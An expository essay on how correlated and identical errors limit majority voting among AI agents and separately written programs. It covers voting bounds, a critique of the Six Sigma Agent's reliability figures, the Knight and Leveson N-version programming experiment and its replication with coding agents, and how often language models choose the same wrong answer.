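Even if wrong agents always give the same wrong answer, the error rate e and error correlation ρ do not determine how often a large vote fails. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that the result also depends on how difficulty is spread over the tasks. Their example has agents that are wrong 5.5% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.12. The table shows three spreads of difficulty that produce these two numbers, and how often a majority vote fails in each case.

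| How difficulty is spread | Five votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 33% of tasks have an error rate of 17%, and the rest have none | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.7% of tasks defeat every agent, 11% defeat none, and the rest have an error rate of 5.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 3.1% of tasks have an error rate just above 50%, and the rest have 4.1% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

If the agents had the same error rate but erred independently, a vote of five would fail 0.15% of the time. All three cases fail more often than that, but adding votes helps some much more than others. The case with the lowest failure rate at five votes can't improve much further, because it includes tasks that every agent gets wrong. The case where a third of the tasks are moderately hard fails more often at five votes, but its failure rate eventually falls to zero as votes are added.

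The two measured numbers do put a ceiling on the failure rate. Anchan and Sen prove that for e below one half, a very large majority vote fails at most this often:

ρe(1 − e) / (ρe(1 − e) + (½ − e)²)

The numerator is the variance of θ. A large vote fails only on tasks where θ is at least ½, and the variance limits what share of tasks can be that far above the average. Cantelli's inequality gives this limit, which is 3.1% in the example. The last row of the table reaches it.

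Anchan and Sen use the limit to decide whether to use a fixed amount of computation for more votes or for letting one agent think longer. If the single agent's error rate levels off above 3.1%, enough votes will do better, regardless of how difficulty is distributed.

The result requires agents that are interchangeable and make errors independently on any given task, so it fits repeated runs of one model better than a committee of different models. It also counts all wrong answers as the same answer, so a plurality vote may do much better than the result suggests. In the one-in-twelve example, the upper limit on the failure rate is 12%, while the actual rate is 8.3% when the wrong agents give the same answer and zero when their answers are split.

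Anyone who wants an exact figure has to assume a particular spread of difficulty, and the assumption then does much of the work. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, suppose that each agent's judgment is the sum of a shared random component and a private one, both with normal (bell-curve) distributions. If λ is the correlation between two agents' judgments, an infinitely large majority is wrong with probability

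Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − e) / √λ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For agents that are wrong 20% of the time, a λ of 0.6 leaves an error rate of about 14%. Li and Hai measured an average λ of about that size between language models from different families that were asked to approve or reject items. The λ in this formula is not the same as ρ, which is the correlation between actually being wrong and is usually smaller.

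In this model, any positive λ leaves some error that voting can't remove. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds that as a group of equally correlated models grows, its error approaches a limit that may be above zero. Li and Hai's limit is always above zero because a normal variable has no upper bound, so there are always a few tasks on which the shared component misleads most agents. Whether real tasks include such cases has to be tested empirically.

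### When every agent is wrong

If all the agents are wrong on a task, a rule that picks one of their answers must also be wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this fact to limit how accurate such a rule can be. If every agent is wrong on a share β of the tasks, the rule can be right on a share of at most 1 − β. This limit applies to every kind of vote, to routers (which choose one model for each question) and to cascades (which run a cheap model first and a stronger one if its answer seems uncertain). It does not apply to systems that write a new answer from parts of several wrong ones.

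Chen acknowledges that this ceiling was known long before language models, and focuses on how people estimate the room for improvement. They usually do this by reporting the average correlation between pairs of models. Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine β, even if each model's error rate is also known.

The three-agent example in the next table shows why. In both columns, each agent is wrong on 20 of 100 tasks and each pair is wrong together on 8, so the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.25.

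| | Errors shared by all three | Errors shared only in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that all three get wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Tasks that exactly two get wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Tasks that exactly one gets wrong | 36 | 12 |
| Tasks that nobody gets wrong | 56 | 64 |
| Ceiling for picking one of the answers | 92% | 100% |
| Majority vote, if wrong answers match | 92% | 76% |

When three agents share errors only in pairs, a perfect router would always be right, but a majority vote is less accurate than a single agent. When all three share their errors, the perfect router is less accurate, but the vote matches it. β therefore sets only an upper limit on the vote's accuracy. How far the vote falls below that limit depends on how often wrong answers outnumber right ones and whether the wrong answers match.

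Repeated runs of one model could not produce the right-hand column. If three agents share the same error rate on any given task and err independently once the task is fixed, then with these figures all three must be wrong on at least 3.2% of tasks. This minimum does not apply to different models, because each can be weak on different tasks.

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of identical wrong outputs probably varies with the input. Chen shows that this problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose that every agent fails on the same 1% of tasks and that agents err independently 10% of the time on the rest. The correlation between two agents' errors is only 0.08. Two agents are both wrong on 2% of tasks and five are all wrong on about 1%, but adding more agents never lowers this below 1%.

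A model with normal distributions, fitted to the same error rate and correlation, predicts instead that β falls towards zero as agents are added. It is right for two agents, since it was fitted to pairs, but it underestimates joint failure in larger groups by a factor that grows with group size. Chen's measurements on real models show such a gap, though a much smaller one than the theory allows.

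Chen therefore recommends measuring β directly, by counting how often all the models fail on a set of questions with known answers. The set must be fairly large. If all the models fail on 5 of 100 questions, the estimate of β is 5%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The low end of that interval gives a cautious upper limit on what any selection rule could achieve.

A small β shows only that improvement is possible. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the gap to correlated errors and conclude that no method of combining the answers could close it without knowing which are right. Their test doesn't establish this, because the vote gave weak models as much weight as strong ones, and a weighted vote might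 have done better.

The 98.4% is also no better than chance. The questions had four options, so if fifteen agents each picked an option at random, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

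## Do the Six Sigma Agent's reliability figures survive coinciding errors?

Coinciding errors make the Six Sigma Agent less reliable than Patel and colleagues claim. They report 3.4 wrong results per million tasks, but their own formula gives about 4,000 per million with the error correlation they measured. Agents giving the same wrong answer is a separate problem, because the published voting rule accepts any answer that three of the first five agents give.

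*The Six Sigma Agent* starts with a single GPT-4o-mini agent that gets 5% of tasks wrong, or 50,000 per million. It reports that a vote of five cuts the error rate to 0.11%, and that a system drawing up to thirteen votes when agents disagree cuts it to 3.4 per million, 14,700 times lower than the single agent's rate. It gives an error rate of 1% for GPT-4o, a larger and more expensive model.

### Calculated rather than counted

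In an appendix, Patel and colleagues write that the defect figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the usual way to calculate how often a majority fails when agents err independently. They describe the kinds of work they tried (invoices, support tickets and contracts) but don't say how many tasks they ran or how many failed. The table compares their figures with the formula's results for agents that are wrong 5% of the time.

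| Votes | Reported defects per million | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 | 1,158 |
| 9 | 80 | 33 |
| 13 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Only the first row roughly agrees. Eleven votes would give 5.8 defects per million, so thirteen is the smallest number of votes that meets the target of 3.4. Patel and colleagues seem to have reported the target in place of the result. They also report exactly 3.4 for all three kinds of work, which is unlikely for measured failure rates, since agents disagreed much more often about contracts than about invoices. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million, they would need to test about 880,000 consecutive tasks without a failure.

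Some of the other arithmetic is also wrong. Patel and colleagues say that reaching the target takes nine agents if each is wrong 1% of the time and eleven if each is wrong 2% of the time, but the formula gives seven and nine. They make a larger error about long jobs, writing that at 3.4 defects per million, a job of 29,400 steps would succeed 99.99% of the time. A job with that success rate could have only 29 steps, and one of 29,400 steps would succeed about 90% of the time.

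The frequency of contested votes looks more like a measurement. The Six Sigma Agent reports that about 11% of tasks needed extra votes with the 60% threshold, which is hard to reconcile with agents that are wrong 5% of the time. Five such agents give an average of 0.25 wrong answers per task. If the system groups all the right answers together, the largest group falls below 60% only when at least three of the five answers are wrong. If that happened on 11% of tasks, the average would be at least 0.33 wrong answers per task. So either the agents were wrong more than 5% of the time, or the system put equivalent right answers in different groups, or it followed a stricter rule than the published one.

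### What a correlation of 0.08 does

Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. Their Theorem 4 states that a vote among agents with error correlation ρ fails at most this often:

(1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × e

Here P_ind is the failure rate of the vote when errors are independent. In the proof's model, the agents are always either all right or all wrong on a share ρ of tasks. On those tasks the vote fails at rate e, the same as a single agent. On all other tasks the agents err independently.

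Corollary 5 then gives the largest correlation at which the system still meets its target, and Patel and colleagues report a value of about 0.99 for eleven agents. This can't be right, because agents with a correlation of 0.99 nearly always fail together. By Theorem 4 itself, they would produce 49,500 defects per million. If T is the target failure rate, setting the formula equal to T and solving for ρ gives

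ρ_max = (T − P_ind) / (e − P_ind)

The published version has e − T in the numerator instead of T − P_ind, so it equals one minus the correct value. For thirteen agents it gives 0.99995, when the correct limit is 0.00005. For eleven agents no limit exists, because the vote misses the target even when errors are independent.

Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.08 between different model families, about 1,700 times the limit for thirteen agents. At that correlation, the formula gives 5,100 defects per million with five votes and 4,000 with thirteen. Nearly all of the 4,000 come from the term ρe, which does not shrink as votes are added. Error diversity can't reduce this term either, because it covers tasks on which no agent has the right answer.

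Even 0.08 is somewhat too low for thirteen votes. The trials used three models, so a thirteen-vote panel has to reuse them, and at least 22 of its 78 pairs of votes come from the same model. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.18 between runs of one model at the system's usual temperature. The average over all pairs is then about 0.11, which raises the result to 5,400 defects per million.

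#### Other measurements of the correlation

Researchers have found much higher correlations on other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same measure as Patel and colleagues on nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, and even the least correlated pair had 0.16. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, and Kohli's figures imply that they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of those.

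These tasks were harder than checking an invoice. The models were wrong about a third of the time, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Models may therefore appear to share an error when the label is debatable. The correlation was still 0.33 on an easier test with two options, where the vote was right 89% of the time. It would be risky to apply the 0.08 figure to other work without measuring again, though these results don't prove it wrong for simple office tasks.

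Li and Hai give reason to doubt that resampling one model helps much. They ran each of 28 models three times on items to approve or reject, at a temperature of 0.7, the same setting the Six Sigma Agent uses. In most cases, a model's three runs behaved almost like copies of each other, and majority voting hardly reduced the loss from errors. In their statistical model, the correlation of about 0.6 between the judgments of different model families corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.27 for agents that are wrong 5% of the time.

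### Why Theorem 4 is not an upper limit

The proof of Theorem 4 covers only one way in which errors can be correlated, and other ways make votes fail more often. In the earlier example, where agents are wrong 60% of the time on one task in twelve and never on the rest, the error rate is 5% and the correlation is 0.58. Theorem 4 limits the failure rate of a very large vote to 2.9%, but the actual rate is 8.3% if all errors on a task are the same. The theorem's formula is a weighted average of e and P_ind, so for agents with an error rate below one half, its result can never exceed a single agent's failure rate, even when voting makes things worse.

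Error rates and pairwise correlations determine only a range for how often a majority is right, as Chen's three-agent example showed. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, explains how to compute the ends of that range.

For five agents with an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.08, the majority's error rate can lie anywhere from zero to 2.1%. Two given agents are both wrong on 0.63% of tasks. There are ten pairs, so the average task has 0.063 pairs in which both agents are wrong. A task with three or more errors has at least three such pairs, so at most 0.063/3, or 2.1%, of tasks can have that many errors. The lower end is zero because joint errors could always involve only two agents at a time, in which case the majority never fails. Theorem 4 gives 0.51%, which is inside the range rather than at its top. Kaniovski's first theorem, which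 assumes no correlation beyond that between pairs, gives a higher value, 0.60%.

A correlation of 0.08 therefore doesn't by itself rule out the Six Sigma target. It does rule it out if the agents share the same error rate on each task and otherwise err independently, as repeated runs of one model do. In the best case, errors are then confined to about 40% of tasks, all equally hard. Each agent is wrong 12.6% of the time on those tasks, and a majority of thirteen is still wrong on 170 of every million tasks overall, fifty times the target. A lower rate requires agents with different weaknesses, or agents whose wrong answers to the same task differ.

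#### A limit that does hold

Patel and colleagues' reference list includes a paper with a valid upper limit. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, studied votes among many decision trees, which are simple classifiers, each trained with some randomness so that they differ. He proved that the failure rate of a very large vote is at most

ρ(1 − s²) / s²

where s, the "strength" of the group, is the average lead of the right answer over the most popular wrong one, as a share of the votes. It has to be positive. With two possible answers and an error rate of 5%, s is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A correlation of 0.08 then allows a failure rate of up to 1.9%, nearly five times the 0.4% that Theorem 4 gives. Breiman expected his limit to be loose, so 1.9% is not a forecast.

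Breiman's approach also accounts for error diversity, which Theorem 4 does not. With more than two answers, the lead depends on how many votes the most popular wrong answer gets, and ρ becomes the correlation between the agents' contributions to that lead. On the hard tasks of the one-in-twelve example, the right answer trails by 20 percentage points if all errors are the same and leads by 20 points if they split evenly among three answers. An intermediate step of his proof, which divides the variance of the lead by s², limits the failure rate to 14% in the first case, where the actual rate is 8.3%, and to 6% in the second, where it is zero.

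### Three matching errors are enough

As in the invoice example, three identical errors out of five meet the 60% threshold, so the published algorithm accepts the wrong answer without drawing more samples. If all the errors on a task are the same, either the right answer or the wrong one always gets at least three of the first five votes, so the system never draws more. Dynamic scaling, which Patel and colleagues credit with cutting defects from 1,100 per million to 3.4, therefore has no effect on such tasks.

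Reaching 3.4 defects per million depends on wrong agents usually giving different answers. If errors are independent, exactly three of five agents err on 1,128 tasks per million, and all three can give the same wrong answer on only about one in 330 of those tasks. If the probability that the three agree equals the stated bound, 1/(r − 1), there must be roughly 330 possible wrong answers. If the wrong answers are equally likely and agents choose among them independently, the probability is 1/(r − 1)², and about 19 are enough (20, counting the rare tasks on which four or five agents err).

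If one wrong answer accounts for more than about 14% of the errors on each task, three errors coincide too often and the system misses its target, however many answers are possible. Errors were far more concentrated than that in the Colombian law test by Manrique and colleagues.

Many office tasks have far fewer than 19 wrong answers. In the case study about the security flaw, the agents had to pick a severity level. If the scale has four levels, three are wrong, and in the best case three erring agents all pick the same one a ninth of the time. That alone produces 125 defects per million, 37 times the target. *Achieving Reliable AI with Six Sigma*, a page on the website of Lyzr, the company behind the system, calls for steps so small that each ends in an answer like "YES" or "NO", which makes all errors on such a step identical.

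#### The stricter rule

A white paper by Lyzr describes a different rule. A vote of 5–0 or 4–1 passes, but a 3–2 split brings in eight more agents, for a total of thirteen. Patel and colleagues may actually have run this version, because eight extra votes on 11% of tasks would add 18% to the cost of five votes, the increase they report.

The next table shows the defects per million under each rule and, for comparison, with thirteen votes on every task. The figures hold if agents err independently 5% of the time and the system groups their answers correctly.

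| Wrong answers | Accept 3 of 5 | Accept 4 of 5 | Always 13 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1,158 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Half go to one answer, the rest to eight others equally | 153 | 2 | below 0.1 |
| Three, equally likely | 135 | 1 | below 0.1 |
| Twenty, equally likely | 3 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

The stricter rule is much better and needs only a little error diversity to reach the target. But it still misses the target on yes-or-no steps, with 31 defects per million. About 30 of these are tasks on which at least four of the first five agents are wrong. Four identical errors count as a confident vote, so the other eight agents never vote and can't correct them. Reaching the 1.0 defects per million that the formula predicts would require thirteen votes on every task, not only on contested ones, which would more than double the cost.

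All the figures in the table hold only if the agents' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.08 and the all-or-nothing pattern of Theorem 4, the agents would all be wrong together on 4,000 tasks per million, and every entry would rise by about that much. The choice of rule would then matter much less than the choice of models.

### What the measurements do support

Patel and colleagues propose countering errors that all agents share by using different model families, varying the temperature and prompts, and adding checks by rule-based software. They also say people still need to supervise the system.

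The correlation figures support the first of these remedies. "The Six Sigma Agent" reports an initial correlation of 0.42 for a single model, which fell to 0.18 with temperature variation and 0.08 across model families. By Theorem 4's formula, this lowers the failure rate of a thirteen-agent vote from 21,000 per million to 9,000 and then to 4,000. The formula is not a guarantee, and the number of tasks behind the correlations is unknown. Still, a twelvefold improvement over a single cheap agent is plausible and would be worth having.

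Patel and colleagues put the more expensive GPT-4o at 10,000 defects per million. By the same formula, the vote of thirteen GPT-4o-mini agents does better than that as long as the correlation between them stays below 0.2. If failures on different steps are independent, an eight-step job would go wrong 34% of the time with a single GPT-4o-mini agent, 8% with GPT-4o and 3% with the vote. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, however, the vote would produce about 20,000 defects per million, twice as many as GPT-4o.

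The case studies support a more modest use of voting: finding the tasks that need a second look. A 3–2 split over the security flaw prompted a human review, even though "Critical" had won after the extra votes. Under the published 60% rule, the system would have moved on to the next step after the first three votes.

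## Do separately written programs fail in the same way?

When people or language models separately write programs from one specification, the programs fail on the same inputs much more often than chance predicts. We know less about how often the programs also return the same wrong output, because most experiments recorded only which programs failed. Researchers at North Carolina State University counted matching wrong outputs and found none in one group of programs and many in another.

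### Why engineers put programs to a vote

Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen proposed N-version programming in 1977. They adapted it from hardware, where engineers install several copies of a critical part and take a majority vote. That works well for parts that fail through wear, since the copies seldom wear out at the same moment. Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so separate teams write the versions. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports on a large NASA experiment, cautions that the success with hardware does not automatically carry over to software, because design mistakes do not come from wear.

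By the mid-1980s, separately written programs were in use on aircraft and railways. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement, so the main danger was that the two programs would give the same wrong output.

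Knight and Leveson (1986) pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the case for multi-version programming depended on identical wrong outputs being very rare, and that nobody had properly tested this. Two earlier experiments had treated outputs as correct whenever they agreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads simulated radar points and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed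 the same faults from all the programs.

The 27 finished programs then ran on a million random inputs. For each input, a program had to return 241 true-or-false values, which were the launch decision and the intermediate results behind it. Knight and Leveson compared these values with those from a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. They recorded a failure if any value differed or the program crashed.

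Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently.

| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

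In a formal test of independence, Knight and Leveson found that the observed count was 100.5 standard deviations above the expected one. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Programs written at different universities still failed on some of the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all 323 of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

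Voting still helped. Based on the counts in the table, at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 702 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a vote among all of them would have been right every time, even if all the wrong outputs had matched.

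### Shared mistakes and shared failures

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and the students had named similar parts as the most difficult. The researchers did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had helped them remove its ambiguities.

The same mistake did not always produce the same failures. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the result in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

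Another mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed on 231 inputs for this reason, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson also describe programs that failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the code. Comparing programs' faults is therefore a poor way to predict whether their outputs will match.

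### Did the programs give the same wrong output?

The 1986 paper counts programs that failed together, whether or not they gave the same wrong output. Whether their outputs match depends on whether the voter compares the 241 values one at a time or as a full list. A single value, such as the launch decision, is either true or false, so all programs that get it wrong agree. The full list has 2²⁴¹ possible versions, so two programs that fail can easily return different lists.

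Suppose one program gets the third value wrong, another gets the ninth wrong, and a third makes no mistake. A voter that compares whole lists finds no majority, because all three lists differ. A voter that compares each value separately gets the third and ninth values right by two votes to one. But if the first program is also wrong about the ninth value, this voter returns the wrong value.

John Kelly, a former student of Avizienis, had criticized Knight and Leveson for comparing whole lists. Knight and Leveson replied that they had repeated the vote value by value and got identical results. If the same groups failed on the same inputs in both votes, most programs in each failing group must have been wrong about the same value, and so have given the same wrong answer. This is indirect evidence that the programs made the same errors as well as failing on the same inputs, although the reply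 gives no figures.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and his former students. One former student, Mark Joseph, objected that an N-version system returns a wrong result only if the errors are similar, while Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs failed. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that returns nothing has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can safely do without an output.

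Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" of N-version programming was that writing programs separately would make *similar* errors unlikely. That is closer to a claim about error diversity than about independence. Knight and Leveson considered "unlikely" too vague to test, so they tested independence, which many reliability calculations assumed. Their result refutes those calculations for this problem, but it does not measure how often errors were alike.

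The critics also argued that a class project with 200 acceptance tests was too casual, and that stricter development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already done their own testing and that the 200 tests were only an entry check. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, though Knight and Leveson conceded that the earlier experiment's inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

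A later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) seemed to support the critics, because only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed from six programs before acceptance. But the experimenters counted faults and did not test whether the programs failed independently. Their 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, while Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left that choice to the programmers.

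The NASA experiment, in which Kelly took part, was a better check. It used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and its results were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently. Voting among three programs cut the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, again a large improvement but smaller than independence predicts.

American regulators expect critical aircraft systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at rates that low.

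### Counts of identical wrong answers

In *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, Vouk and McAllister (1991) counted identical wrong answers, which Knight and Leveson had not done. They compared three numerical outputs from early versions of the 20 NASA programs, which still contained many faults, on 500 tests. They called an answer "identical-and-wrong" if it was incorrect and two or more programs gave it, within a small tolerance.

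Among 17 of the programs, eight gave the same wrong answer on 15 occasions. No more than eight ever gave the same wrong answer. Eight votes out of 17 are not a majority, but they can be a plurality if the other programs give different wrong answers.

In small groups, how often wrong answers match depends a lot on which programs are chosen. In one group of three, at least two programs were wrong on 291 of the 500 tests, but their wrong answers never matched. In another, at least two were wrong on 156 tests, and wrong answers matched on 34 of those, or 22%. Both groups produced decimal numbers, so they had equally many possible wrong answers.

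When wrong answers differed, a plurality vote often picked the right answer even without a majority. In one group of five programs, the right answer had a majority on only 285 of 500 tests. It had a plurality on another 181 and won a random tie-break on nine, for a total of 475.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Language models have removed the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, the cost of paying several teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code. They asked each of 23 models for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

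On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Nearly all of these failures had one cause. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

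The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and at different companies. The published voting results imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. They probably also gave the same wrong output, because the mistake changes a true-or-false condition and the rest of the 241 values follow from the conditions by fixed rules. Programs with no other fault should therefore return identical lists.

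Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote, which they consider strong evidence that voting is useful. But more than half of the 387 comes from a single bad program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Voting helped much less on the 419 shared inputs, where a single program fails 37.5% of the time and a vote of three still fails 31% of the time. A vote among all 48 would have been right on those inputs, because 30 of the programs handled them correctly.

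### Other studies of model-written programs

Larger studies, which cover more than one specification, have found similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs for 224 contest problems from twelve models, most of them small or well behind the current best. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Among the rest, about 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance predicts, and 72% did so on tests at the limits of the permitted inputs.

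A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. The best mixed pair of models solved 97% of problems, slightly fewer than the best model alone, which solved 98%. These figures count a vote as failed whenever most of the programs fail a test, even if their outputs differ, so a plurality vote might do better.

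The authors also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they looked only at overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. As with the forgotten 180-degree case, one misunderstanding can lead to different failures.

Mistakes may differ more between people and models than within either group. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written programs with thousands that people had submitted to a programming website years earlier. A pair counts as failing only if both programs fail. The table shows how many times less often a pair fails than a single program, for two of the paper's three tasks.

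| Task and failure rate of one program | Two by people | Two by models | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest number sequence, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,344 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Divisibility of factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In some comparisons on the first task, mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures were independent, because models tended to succeed where people failed. These figures hold only if someone can tell which program is right when the two disagree. They also become unreliable at very low failure rates, where one remaining fault can largely determine the result. On the third task, models failed most tests together, apparently because they did not follow the required output format.

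Agents also fail together on larger software jobs. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran 30 agents based on two Claude models on 55 real bug reports. On 23 of the reports (42%), most of the agents failed. A single agent failed on 36% on average, and the difference could be due to chance. On some reports, every agent failed. These counts don't show whether the failed repairs were alike.

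### Voting on what programs do

Several current methods for choosing among model-written programs rely on error diversity. They run the candidates on test inputs and prefer behavior that many of them share. *UCoder* (2025) explicitly assumes that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". However, its formal definition groups programs by which tests they pass, so programs that fail the same tests are grouped together even if their outputs differ. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) picks the program whose behavior differs least from the others, which works better than using the base model without a vote.

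Such methods fail when one mistake is more common than the right solution. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The task was to replace the question marks in a string of letters so that a second string appears within it in order. Only 7% of the model's programs were correct, while 23% were wrong in the same way because they did not correctly track the position in the second string. At these rates, generating more programs makes the methods more likely to choose the wrong answer.

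The same task can also have more than one correct answer. If the first string is "??" and the second is "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct. Correct programs can then split their votes, while programs that share a mistake all vote for the same wrong answer.

The problem remains when programs are compared by their text instead of their behavior. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, found that choosing the programs most similar to the rest led to a "popularity trap", in which common but wrong solutions won. Textual similarity does not show how often the programs' outputs matched.

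## How often do language models give the same wrong answer, and why?

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong option much more often than they would by chance. In the largest study, they did so 42% of the time on one test and 60% on another. Patel and colleagues cite the self-consistency experiments by Wang and colleagues for both independence and error diversity, but those experiments include no counts of matching wrong answers. They show only that voting raised accuracy on all four models.

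Voting can raise accuracy even if many wrong answers match. A vote among 40 PaLM answers was still wrong on 25.6% of the grade-school problems. If no two wrong answers matched, two right answers out of 40 would be enough to win. A model that solves a problem on only one try in ten gets at least two right answers in 40 tries 92% of the time. So on each problem the vote got wrong, either the right answer came up at most once or some wrong answers matched, but we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

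### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues measured the coincidence rate directly, using recorded answers from two public leaderboards. One is run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the other, HELM, is run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers were the same. The Hugging Face data cover 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The HELM data cover 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options.

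The table gives their averages, along with two of Ding's much smaller comparisons on graduate-level science questions. Ding's chance rates account for the models' tendency to pick certain option letters.

| Models compared | Same wrong answer, if both wrong | Expected by chance | Effective number of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 0.42 | 0.13 | 2.4 |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
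| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 1.4 |

The conversion to effective numbers is rough because each rate is an average over many questions, but a question with nine wrong options behaves on average as if it had two or three. The coincidence rate can't exceed the share of errors that go to the most common wrong answer, so on the Hugging Face questions that share must average at least 42%. The Six Sigma Agent misses its target once that answer's share passes about 14%, though exam questions are harder than most of the office work it is meant for.

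Every pair of models in the Hugging Face data gave the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts when both missed a question, as did 97.5% of the pairs in the HELM data. Two of Meta's Llama models, one a version of the other that can also read images, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. A Google model and one from a company called Writer did so on 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

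According to a regression estimate, two Hugging Face models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both get wrong if they come from different companies and have different base architectures. The estimated rate is 6.6 percentage points higher if they share a company and 7.6 points higher if they share an architecture.

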